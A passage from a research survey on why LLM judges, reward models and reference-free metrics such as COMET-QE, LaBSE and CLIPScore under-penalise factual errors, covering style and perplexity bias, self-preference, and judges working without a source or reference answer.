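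On these pairs, leading reward models chose the correct response 46.6% of the time on average. Choosing at random would give about 50%, and always choosing the more elaborate response would give 0%. So style had slightly more influence than accuracy, but accuracy still counted. The prompts also cover code, mathematics and safety, so the result is not specific to factual errors.

Evidence on newer judges is mixed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) altered responses to trigger twelve kinds of bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's susceptibility averaged 10.2 (higher is worse) and ranged from 1.7 to 22.1 depending on the bias. Irrelevant features can therefore sway even a strong judge, though some hardly affect it.

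*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, which classified answers as right or wrong with an average accuracy of 96.5%. On items where judges nearly all agreed, some judges made only lenient mistakes and others only strict ones. More reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency. Accuracy this high leaves little room for style to raise grades much when the verdict is simply right or wrong. But the study varied the judges and not the wording of the answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of style directly.

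*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found no consistent preference for longer passages when every passage contained the true answer. A GPT judge chose the longer passage 52% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on another, while a Llama judge chose it 43.5% and 55.5% of the time. These results may differ from Wu and Aji's because these judges were looking for an answer to a specific question, whereas Wu and Aji's were rating overall quality.

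### Surface cues in trained metrics

Trained metrics can also rely on surface features. To find out how much they do, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict whether people had labelled a summary as consistent with its source. The network received only measurements of the text, such as how many word pairs and names the summary shared with the source, how similar their sentences were, and how much shorter the summary was.

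They then sorted other summaries by how well the network did on them. A summary was easy if the network was right and confident, hard if it was wrong and confident, and medium otherwise. For example, a summary that copies a sentence from the source but changes one name would probably be hard, because almost all of it matches the source.

All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. The two older metrics, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, already dropped sharply on the medium summaries. UniEval, MiniCheck and a direct prompt to GPT-4o-mini declined less on the harder summaries.

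The drop suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same cues as the network, but some of it would occur even if they didn't. If people mislabelled a summary, a network that judged it correctly would count as wrong, and the summary could end up in the hard group, where a perfect metric would also be marked wrong. The cues also measure overlap with the source rather than writing quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of fluent wording.

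In another experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace rewrote summaries without changing the meaning, and compared the effect on scores with that of correcting a factual error. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores when a rewrite added a negation. For example, one rewrite said the author "did not realize" a test wasn't on a certain day, where the original said the author "mistakenly believed" it was. GPT-4o-mini was less sensitive to such changes and consistently gave the corrected summaries higher scores.

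### Whether judges favour probable text

Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text, with lower values for more probable text. If the text has T tokens and the model gives each token xᵢ the probability p(xᵢ) after reading the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(xᵢ))

Because perplexity averages log-probabilities over all tokens, one surprising word changes it little. Suppose a model assigns "August 5" a thousandth of the probability of "July 4", and the rest of the answer is equally probable with either date. The wrong date multiplies the perplexity of a 40-token answer by 1000^(1/40), an increase of about 19%. In a 400-token answer, the increase is under 2%. A judge that graded by perplexity would hardly deduct anything for the wrong date, even if its model had learned the right one. Bad grammar affects many words, so it would lower the grade much more.

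Perplexity seems to influence the grades of real LLM judges, though they don't grade by it alone. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on sentences written from structured data and on corrections of ungrammatical sentences. They put the judge's and human scores for each text on the same scale, subtracted the human score from the judge's, and correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means the judge overrates probable text compared with people.

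The correlations were 0.38 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5 on the two tasks, and 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2 13B. On the sentences written from data, GPT-3.5's bias was stronger for relevance (0.43) and coverage of the data (0.40) than for fluency (0.26), even though probability should have less to do with whether a sentence covers the data than with whether it reads well.

This evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. Their formula also doesn't divide by length, so shorter sentences tend to count as more probable. A judge that overlooked missing facts might therefore overrate short sentences, and would then seem biased towards probable text.

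Replacing random examples in the prompt with eight strongly biased ones, each with its human score, reduced the bias on the data task from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2. The judges' agreement with people also rose, so the bias probably caused some of their mistakes.

### Whether this explains self-preference

LLM judges often favour their own answers, perhaps because a model usually assigns high probability to its own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this bias on pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

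Most of the open models tested also favoured answers with lower perplexity, several of them more strongly than people did. For most, it made little difference whether the model had written the answer. This supports the idea that self-preference is a preference for familiar text. But that explanation is untested for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because its perplexity values weren't available. People's preferences also depend on taste. In one example, people preferred a plain list of blue objects, while GPT-4 preferred its own list, which began with a disclaimer that it couldn't see.

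*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided the problem of taste by using criteria that software can check. Judges had to predict whether a program would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly predicted success for 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures were 30% and 17%.

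Stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, which accounts for some of the gap. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by difficulty, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times more likely to overrate its own programs in every group with data except the easiest, where it overrated none.

This result could arise even if GPT-5 doesn't prefer probable text, because GPT-5 may misunderstand a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges it. A judge that repeats its own error can seem to favour its own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that simple comparisons can also fail to separate bias from real differences in quality.

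Pombal and colleagues also grouped outputs by perplexity for nine open-weight judges. If probability fully explained self-preference, judges should treat their own and other models' outputs alike when both are equally probable. Among the most probable outputs, judges overrated their own 1.03 times as often as other models' on medical criteria and 0.94 times as often on simple instructions, which is close to equal treatment. On programming, the ratio was 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), so probability may not be the whole cause there. There was too little data on less probable outputs to say more.

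### English answers and other languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, give better evidence that probability is not the only cause. They had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. One answer was in English and the other in another language, and the English answer was correct half the time. This design varies accuracy and language independently, much as the four-version test does with accuracy and polish. The judges included GPT-5.1, and most favoured English answers, at least when the question was in English.

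English text is usually more probable, so a preference for probable text might explain this. To check, Zhou and colleagues measured the perplexity of both answers, after rewriting them to match the judge's usual way of answering. They then fitted two models of the judge's preference y:

y = α₀ + α₁ · Δppl

y = β₀ + β₁ · Δppl + a separate term for each language pair

Here Δppl is the difference in log perplexity between the two answers. If probability explained everything, the language terms would add nothing.

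The correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the language terms improved the fit a lot for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, but only slightly for Chinese. A judge could also prefer English more strongly than the difference in perplexity predicted.

Perplexity is hard to measure fairly across languages, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in measuring it could make the language effect look larger than it is. The extra effect for Yoruba may also have little to do with style. Some judges were close to chance even when both answers were in Yoruba, so they may not have understood the answers. But poor understanding is a separate cause from probability, so the findings still count against explaining everything by probability.

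### When the judge does not know the fact

The clearest examples of judges' ignorance come from a dialogue study, *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023). It took 91 questions with a single correct answer from Chinese conversations and paired each with three false answers, some naming places that don't exist. The judges graded the answers without being given the facts.

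ChatGPT judged two answers in a conversation about where in Japan the film director Hayao Miyazaki is from. It scored the true answer, Tokyo, 0.9 out of 1 for consistency, which included agreement with the facts, and the false answer, Taipei, 1.0. Fluent wording can't explain the higher score, because ChatGPT rated the false answer less fluent, at 0.8 compared with 0.9. This is only one example, but in another, ChatGPT gave 0.9 and 0.85 to two false hometowns for the director Wim Wenders.

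Missing information does not fully explain the judge's lenient scores. In a second set of conversations, the judge, ChatGPT, received a description of a video, and the false answers contradicted it. In the published example, the description mentions one man. ChatGPT gave 1.0 for consistency to an answer that there was only one person and 0.9 to an answer that there was "not only one".

Prior knowledge can also distort a judge's scores when the source contradicts it. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4o-mini score how well summaries agreed with Wikipedia articles altered to include false claims. In 3.1% of cases, the model scored a true summary that contradicted the altered article higher than a false summary that agreed with it. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

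This could be due to the model's knowledge or to the probability it assigns to the text. The two are hard to separate, because a model that has learned a fact usually assigns a higher probability to a sentence stating it. Wording is an unlikely cause in either case, since the altered claims differed from the originals mainly in their facts.

### Polished medical and legal text

These problems can occur together in specialist subjects, where an answer can use the right terms in the right tone and still be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies and reports cases in which judges rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, mistook good organisation for completeness, and treated a confident tone as a sign of expertise.

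Judges' explanations can also be misleading. In one study of diagnosis codes, judges confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and misread the medical history, which made the graded models look better than they were. Someone who relies on the explanation to check the grade may miss such mistakes when it is written in fluent medical language.

Overall, though, the review is favourable to LLM judges. Median agreement with experts was 83% across 13 studies that reported it. But in one study, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with people when checking medical concepts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. The review doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of missing knowledge, so either could have caused these failures.

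People can be misled in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the examiners on a Polish legal exam praised the style of AI-written judgments and at first thought the judgments were legally sound. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated answers with major factual errors (1025) slightly above correct answers with bad grammar (1015). An LLM judge that agrees with such graders may make the same mistake, so tests of whether style raises grades need experts who check the facts.

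### What best explains missed subtle errors

When a judge under-penalises a single wrong date in a fluent answer, the best-supported explanation is that it lacks the fact or doesn't check it. The correct and wrong versions are equally well written, so an ordinary bonus for style would apply equally to both. Failing to check seems to matter as much as lacking the fact. In the Korean study, GPT-4o detected many of the errors it had missed once it was shown the correct version alongside.

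A style bonus better explains why judges sometimes prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. The evidence for this bonus is good for 2023 judges and 2024 reward models, but weaker for current judges. A preference for probable text likely contributes too, but its effect is hard to isolate because good style and familiar facts both make text more probable.

It remains unclear whether polished wording makes judges deduct less for the same error. RM-Bench's data could help answer this for reward models by showing whether they pick the correct response less often when both responses are elaborate than when both are concise. For LLM judges, the four-version test would need to include current models and experts' deductions for comparison. Researchers could also put the relevant fact in the judge's prompt in half the trials. If the judge then deducted the right amount in both styles,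 missing knowledge would probably explain any smaller deductions in the other trials. If it still deducted less in polished text, the wording would be at least part of the cause.

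## What a judge misses without the source or a reference answer

A judge can catch some errors only by comparing the text with a source or reference answer. For example, if a summary says a board meeting was on Tuesday, a judge can't tell whether that is right without the minutes.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to the score. Let E(Tuesday) and E(Thursday) be the scores a judge gives the two versions without seeing the minutes. If the board met on Tuesday, the judge's deduction for the error is

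D = E(Tuesday) − E(Thursday)

If the board met on Thursday, the scores stay the same but the other version is wrong, so the deduction is −D. When the judge has no reason to think either day more likely, the deductions cancel out over many summaries and average zero. If human graders with the minutes would deduct two points, the judge under-penalises the error by an average of two points (U = 2).

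A stricter judge that takes a point off for any date it can't confirm still doesn't penalise the error itself. The correct and incorrect versions both lose the point, so the difference between their scores is still zero.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) generalises the argument. Let y be the output, let w be everything the output had to respect, such as the minutes, and let a(y, w) be the correct verdict on y given w. If a(y, w) and a(y, w′) differ, a judge that sees only y must return the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing cannot recover information a signal never carried. A more capable judge helps only if it knows something about w from elsewhere.

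### A careful answer that was wrong

A real case comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers from systems that retrieve passages and then answer from them. Human annotators marked the errors. One user asked the average cost of building a second storey onto a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them.

Kumar and colleagues gave a judge this answer alone, and it found no error in any of three runs. When they added the passages, the judge cited one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500.

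The answer declined to guess, which is usually what a good system does when information is missing. Its false claim was about what the passages contained, so there was no wrong figure to look up, and knowing typical building costs wouldn't have exposed the error.

### How much the source adds

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho used public datasets to test how access to the source affects a judge. They kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only whether the judge received the material that the output had to be consistent with. The main comparison used three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini.

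One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. A second test used 300 RAGTruth answers, 50 of them free of errors. In the second test, the judges had to quote the words that were in error, and the F1 score measured how well their quotations overlapped with the words annotators had marked. The table gives the range across the three judges.

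| Test | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| RAGTruth, F1 | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| RAGTruth, share of error-free text flagged as wrong | 73–80% | 25–57% |

In both tests, the best judge without the source did worse than the worst judge with it. On RAGTruth, Opus scored highest without the passages, at 0.217, and Gemini scored lowest with them, at 0.336. Without the document, the three judges' balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact differed by only 0.022, so using a better judge helped very little. Results from three models can't show that lacking the source limits every judge's accuracy, but the argument about the board meeting gives a reason to expect a limit for claims about private documents.

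Even with the source, an F1 of 0.476 leaves many errors missed or wrongly located. On two other sets, the source raised Gemini's balanced accuracy only slightly, from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. Gemini had the evidence but apparently failed to use it at that length.

Having the source helped the judge most with errors it could not detect from the text alone. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. For categories with all the evidence outside the text, the source raised the share of errors the judge found by an average of 21 percentage points. It lowered that share by 10 points when all the evidence was in the text, as with bad grammar. The rank correlation between the location of the evidence and the gain from the source was 0.65, or 0.58 after excluding two sets of translations from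 English, in which the source made the judge worse.

Checking an answer for internal contradictions is a poor substitute for checking it against the source, because most RAGTruth errors conflict only with the passages. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge that lacked the source a tool for detecting such contradictions, the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. Its false positives also fell, from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer.

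The number of extra errors a judge finds with the source depends on the counting method. In a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 366 without the passages and 514 with them when a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Counting an error as found whenever the judge had quoted the marked words reversed the result, to 95% without the passages and 92% with them. Without the passages, the judge had quoted so much text that it covered nearly every error by accident. No person checked the matches. The LLM-AggreFact result is more reliable because it only compares verdicts with human labels and needs no matching.

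Kumar and colleagues also wrote down 83 predictions with numerical thresholds before the relevant runs. They tested 81, and 32 met their thresholds. The effect was at least in the predicted direction in 50 cases and went the other way in 18, and there was no clear effect in 13. They kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm that the predictions were written before the runs.

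All of the paper's predictions about how the LLM judges would do on LLM-AggreFact held, including that every judge would score at most 0.65 without the document and at least 0.75 with it. But most of the numerical predictions derived from a theory in cybernetics (the study of control systems) failed, and so did every attempt to predict results for single items from measures of information. The finding that judges need the source is therefore much better supported than the theory behind it.

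### Why a judge without the source can look strict

The judges in these experiments were not lenient when they lacked the source. On FRANK, a collection of news summaries with a label for each sentence, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, those figures fell to 84% and 31%, so the article helped only by reducing false alarms.

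Complaints this indiscriminate carry little information. A deduction for an error depends on the gap between the two rates, which was 13 percentage points without the article and about 54 with it.

The judge was strict partly because it had a list of defects to look for and the team counted a complaint if it appeared in any of three runs. A judge that only rates a response may instead be too lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. It found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from run to run, and suggests that most responses look good in isolation. Depending on the task, a judge without evidence may give nearly everything a high score or find fault with nearly everything. In both cases, it judges a correct text and its damaged copy much the same.

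Giving a judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. On RAGTruth, Gemini averaged 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no passages, 20.9 with passages for a different question, and 7.5 with the right passages. Systems that retrieve evidence automatically run this risk, since a failed search may return a plausible but irrelevant document.

Irrelevant documents did much less damage when the right one was also there. Adding up to ten of them lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge also did almost as well with only part of the source. On 166 answers, it found 91% of the errors when given the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the material, and 93% when given the full source. It made slightly more false complaints with the shorter material. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false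 complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Asking the judge to restate the source in its own words before judging did not help. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665.

False complaints do more harm when software acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answers to 300 questions after reading complaints from Gemini, which saw the question and the answer but not the source. The share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. Telling Llama to revise without giving it any complaints lowered the share to 74%, so the instruction to revise may explain most of the loss.

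A test of instruction-following, in which the judge saw the response but not the instructions, gave a clearer result. After one round of revision based on the judge's complaints, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, while a plain request to revise raised it to 87%. The judge-based revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that had been met. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but many judges don't see the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. When the judge saw the user's request without the formatting and length requirements, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

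Giving the judge the source made its feedback safer, though how much it helped depended on the judge. When the judges had the source, Gemini's complaints raised accuracy on the 300 questions by about one point, which is within the noise, and Claude Haiku 4.5's raised it by 16 points.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Many texts have no source to check them against. If a user asks a chatbot an accounting question, for example, the judge has only the question, the response and its own knowledge.

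Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much depends on that knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with model answers. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and uses a simplified accounting treatment for low-value items. The user wants to know the effect on her accounts for 2023. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and the lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense is

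10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875

A response could explain the accounting rule correctly but report an expense of $10,500 because it overlooks the April start. It would read as well as the correct response. To catch the error, the judge must do the calculation itself or be given the correct result.

Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, and had six models answer all 200. Three people marked each response and counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the team could compare how well each model judged responses to questions it had answered correctly and to questions it had got wrong.

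The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa. In some trials the judge first wrote its own answer and used that as the reference.

| Task | GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct response of two | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choosing the correct response of two | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
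| Marking one response | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Marking one response | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it could not answer. Adding the reference raised agreement (kappa) from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same pairs of responses, so although those questions may be harder to mark in general, GPT-4o could judge them once it had the answer. The other four judges also improved greatly with a human reference on questions they had got wrong. Phi-4's kappa, for example, rose from −0.08, slightly worse than chance, to 0.75 when choosing between two responses.

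A popular remedy is to ask the judge to work out its own answer first. Here, this helped GPT-4o only on questions the model could already answer. On the others, GPT-4o compared the responses with its own wrong answer.

A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people better with human references than GPT-4o did with references it wrote itself. But writing and checking each financial question and its answer took about an hour.

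The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with human references that the team had altered to be wrong. A subtle error in the reference can therefore be worse than having no reference. Such errors are not rare. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions, they found 15 with a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

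Earlier work also suggests that judges do better with a reference answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that a model that had failed a question could still judge other answers to it accurately when given the reference. In the FBI study, GPT-4-Turbo rarely gave a faulty answer full marks when it also had the original answer.

All these judges are from 2024 or earlier. Today's models could answer many more of the questions, which moves the boundary but probably doesn't remove it. Developers tend to test new models on hard questions, and a judge with similar training is likely to lack some of the same facts as the tested model, so it would be least reliable on the questions where that model makes the most mistakes.

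### Whether missing knowledge makes judges lenient

Low agreement could mean that a judge accepts wrong answers or that it rejects right ones. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) provide evidence on which way judges err. Working in three languages, they first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared.

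Without a reference, the judges tended to accept too many wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of their verdicts in some settings, though the typical effect was smaller. The changes were generally for the better, judging by human annotations of some of the answers. Kranti and Vajjala recommend checking a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the problem is structural, because a judge's verdict does not track whether an answer is correct when the judge has no reference.

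A judge can also reject correct answers. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini on HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. Gemini flagged 20% of the correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. The question contained no evidence about the answer, but it may have prompted Gemini to generate its own answer and flag any that differed. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts were also worded slightly differently.

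Both directions make errors harder to detect. If a judge has learned the wrong date for the Declaration, August 5, it will accept that date and mark the correct one as an error, and U will be larger than the whole human deduction.

### When the judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the source

Even a judge that has the source may not rely on it. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the judges had the full news article and still did poorly at recognising additions that were true but unsupported by the article, such as the remark that Belfast is in the United Kingdom.

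To find out why, Qi and colleagues examined 30 of the errors GPT-4o made while reasoning step by step. In 19 of them, GPT-4o reported no hallucination, either because it relied on prior knowledge or because it treated the added detail as coming from the article. In another nine, it labelled an addition as false for lack of evidence. The remaining two were reasoning failures, a category that includes identifying unfaithful content but still calling the summary faithful.

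How much this matters depends on the purpose of the check. A true addition, such as where Belfast is, does a newspaper reader no harm, but a lawyer who needs a summary of exactly what a witness said can't accept any additions, even true ones. GPT-4o was much better at noticing false additions than true ones, so these results show under-penalising mainly when summaries are judged on faithfulness to the source, and much less when they are judged on factuality.

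Looking up each claim separately helped somewhat. Retrieving the most relevant part of the article and background knowledge at the same time corrected nine of the 19 cases that GPT-4o had passed as clean. Checking the article first and then searching for whatever was missing corrected 11. Over the whole benchmark, this two-step method raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.46 to 0.50 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B's from 0.33 to 0.46. Without retrieval, Qwen 2.5 14B, also a smaller model, did as well as GPT-4o.

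A judge can treat a reference answer in the same way, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training.

### When a reference helps and when it misleads

Developers may want to give the judge only a reference answer, because they often have one and it is shorter than the source. Whether this works depends on how many different outputs would be acceptable.

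Kumar and colleagues tested this with Gemini on two tasks. In FRANK, summaries of the same news article can reasonably include different facts. In HaluEval, each question has one correct answer, and the source is a passage of background knowledge. The FRANK figures for errors found with only a reference can be calculated from the other two figures in that row.

| Task | Judge also receives | Errors flagged | Correct text flagged | Balanced accuracy |
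|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| News summaries | Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| News summaries | Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| News summaries | Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |
| Questions | Nothing | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| Questions | Background passage | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Questions | Reference answer | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |

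For the questions, giving the judge the reference answer helped even more than giving it the passage. Some of that advantage arises because correct answers usually repeat the reference, which makes them easy to accept. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers, which is harder to explain this way.

For the summaries, having a reference was no better than having none. A reference summary shows one acceptable selection of facts. In the Leeds example, it might report that the board approved the budget but leave out the day of the meeting. A judge with only that summary can't detect that "Thursday" is wrong. If it treats anything missing from the reference as unsupported, it will also flag the correct day, Tuesday. Similarly, Valjakka and colleagues found that with short reference answers, a strict prompt led a judge to label true additions as hallucinations.

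The reference also did harm when the judge had the article, which is more surprising. The article should have settled any doubt the reference raised, but false alarms rose from 31% to 70% of correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compares the two short summaries because that is easier than finding the relevant passage in the article, but they did not test this explanation. The result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, although two further runs gave almost the same numbers.

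References can still be useful for open-ended tasks if developers check how the judge uses them. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, legally equivalent solutions may be worded very differently. Three LLM judges from different developers receive the case, a reference solution and the essay, and the benchmark uses the median of their scores. The judges also grade three controls for every case: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts.

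These controls would expose a judge that gives high marks to any text that sounds like legal writing, or one that ignores which case it is grading. They can't show whether a judge marks down a sound solution because its reasoning differs from the reference. To test that, developers would need correct solutions that argue the case differently, and the judge should not deduct points from them.

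## How reference-free metrics score wrong translations and captions

Learned metrics need much less compute than LLM judges. CLIPScore, for example, can score about 4,000 image captions a minute on one consumer graphics card (Hessel et al., 2021). Reference-free metrics still receive the source sentence or the image. Whether they penalise an error enough depends on how they compute a score from that input.

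### How the scores are computed

COMET-QE, a reference-free translation metric from 2020, belongs to a family of metrics that Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. Its developers started with a language model that had already learned from text in many languages. The model turns the source sentence and the translation into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their content, and a small network on top turns the vectors into one score. The developers then trained the whole system on human ratings of past translations. Training makes the squared difference between the human rating y and the metric's score ŷ as small as possible:

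loss = (y − ŷ)²

The ordinary version, COMET, works in the same way but also receives a reference translation.

A metric trained to minimise squared error can deduct too little for an error even when its scores are right on average. Suppose people would give a correct translation 90 out of 100 and the same one with a wrong date 60. If the error is 30% likely given the evidence available to the model, the score with the smallest expected loss is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81. When the translation does contain the error, the metric deducts 9 points and people would deduct 30, so U is 21. This effect follows from the mathematics, but it is unknown how much of the leniency of real metrics it explains.

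Embedding similarity doesn't use human ratings. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole sentence, and a model such as LaBSE learns to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. The metric is the cosine of the angle between the source embedding s and the translation embedding t:

cos(s, t) = (s · t) / (|s| |t|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

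CLIPScore applies the same idea to images. It uses CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Training raised the cosine between each image and its own caption and lowered the cosine between that image and other captions. For a caption embedding c and an image embedding v,

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

In practice the cosines run from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to roughly 0 to 1. The penalty for an error grows by the same factor, so if a wrong word lowers the cosine from 0.32 to 0.30, CLIPScore falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The multiplication doesn't change which of two captions scores higher.

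### Why one wrong word may change the score so little

Suppose a Spanish translation of "Common symptoms include fever, dry cough and fatigue" adds muscle pain to the list. Almost everything in the translation still matches the source. A metric that compares whole sentences represents the extra symptom in the same few hundred numbers as the rest of the sentence.

*ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) planted errors in human translations of texts about COVID-19 and measured the effect on the cosine between source and translation. For Spanish, the average cosine was 0.908 for correct translations, 0.868 for those with an addition that changed the meaning, and 0.863 for those with a negation or an opposite. Using a stronger adjective or adverb, such as "high fever" for "fever", lowered the cosine to 0.886, about half the drop for a serious error, although the paper counts this change as minor.

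The drops have been measured and are small, but the explanations for this are more conjectural. One possible reason is that models like CLIP learn mostly from easy comparisons. The wrong captions in training usually belong to other images, so a model can reject a caption about a beach for a photo of a kitchen without checking details such as the number of plates. Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, attribute the small drops to the underlying models' weak grasp of detail and suggest training them on captions that are nearly right.

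Researchers have a different explanation for COMET-QE's problems with very bad translations. It was trained mostly on ratings of reasonable translations, so it had few terrible ones to learn from. If either explanation is right, adding the missing kind of example to the training data should help.

### Translations that have nothing to do with the source

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied the most severe errors. They trained a standard German–English translation model and ran it on about 1.3 million sentences it had not seen in training. They used ten detection methods to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators annotated 3,415 of them. About 60% were correct, most of the others had ordinary errors, and 294 were hallucinations.

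The team classed a translation as a hallucination only if it was detached from the source, so a wrong name or date counted as an ordinary error. One hallucination came from a German sentence inviting guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

A metric flagged a translation if the score it gave was among the lowest 0.4% of all scores. COMET-QE was good at flagging ordinary errors, about as good as COMET, which had a reference. But it flagged fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET and missed almost all the fully detached ones, like the sentence about the staff. The translation model's own confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the words it wrote, was a much better indicator of hallucinations.

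COMET-QE did well on one type of hallucination, in which the translation keeps repeating a phrase. A reader can spot repetition from the translation alone, but needs the German to see that the sentence about the staff is wrong, because it is good English. COMET-QE's results would make sense if it relied heavily on how a translation reads, but the study did not test that.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested more methods on the same translations. COMET and COMET-QE scores did not separate hallucinations from less severe errors. When COMET-QE was set to catch 90% of the fully detached translations, only 6% of the translations it flagged were fully detached, compared with 70% for LaBSE.

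LaBSE was also the only method that clearly ordered the translations by severity, scoring fully detached ones lowest, partly detached ones higher and the rest highest. LASER, another embedding model, did much worse, so using cosine similarity isn't enough to produce this ordering. Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to LaBSE's training, which taught it to rank the right translation of a sentence above others.

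However, LaBSE failed to detect most of the ordinary errors. A good translation with one wrong name is still close to the source in meaning, unlike an unrelated sentence. LaBSE and COMET-QE had nearly opposite weaknesses, so a developer who tested either one on a single type of error could easily misjudge it.

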